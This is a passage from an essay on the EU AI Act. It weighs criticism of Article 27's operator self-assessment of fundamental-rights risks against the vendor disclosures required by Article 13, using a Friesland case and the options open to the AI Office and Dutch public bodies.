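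Critics say the same article turns self-assessment into law. The operator decides which groups are affected, how serious the risks are and when to update its answers. The notification to the regulator includes the operator's conclusions but doesn't show whether they are right. Boonstra and colleagues describe a stricter version proposed by the European Parliament, which would have required "a detailed plan" for mitigating harm to fundamental rights. The final text requires operators to state only the measures they will take if the risks become real.

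*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* takes a position between the two. It supports the Act but warns that operators could appear compliant just by ticking boxes, while paperwork makes it harder for clinicians to adapt to a patient's needs. The paper was published on behalf of the Z-Inspection initiative, which has an interest in recommending its own method as the remedy, but the warning fits what happened with voluntary questionnaires.

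Friesland offers a rough test of the critics' case. A conscientious official could have completed the six parts of Article 27 in a few days. She would probably have thought of farmers, since their protests over nitrogen were in the news. She would have relied on the vendor's report for the software's accuracy. The panel found out what the vendor's accuracy figure measured because its specialists could read the code and discussed it with ecologists who knew how the maps were made. Article 27 would not have led her to make the same checks.

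The supporters' best argument may rest on Article 13, which requires the vendor of a high-risk system to tell operators how accurate it is, what its known limits are and which foreseeable uses could put people at risk. The Norwegian shop that completed the EU checklist had no such information and had to guess. A hospital that had it could give much better answers, even if nobody reviewed its answers.

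The AI Office can still influence how useful the answers are. It could use its template to ask operators for the evidence behind each answer and to let them write "we don't know", which the EU's voluntary checklist does not allow. Adding a question about whether the operator needs the system would be harder, because the law doesn't require an answer. Dutch public bodies can voluntarily answer that question from FRAIA and attach the result to their notification.
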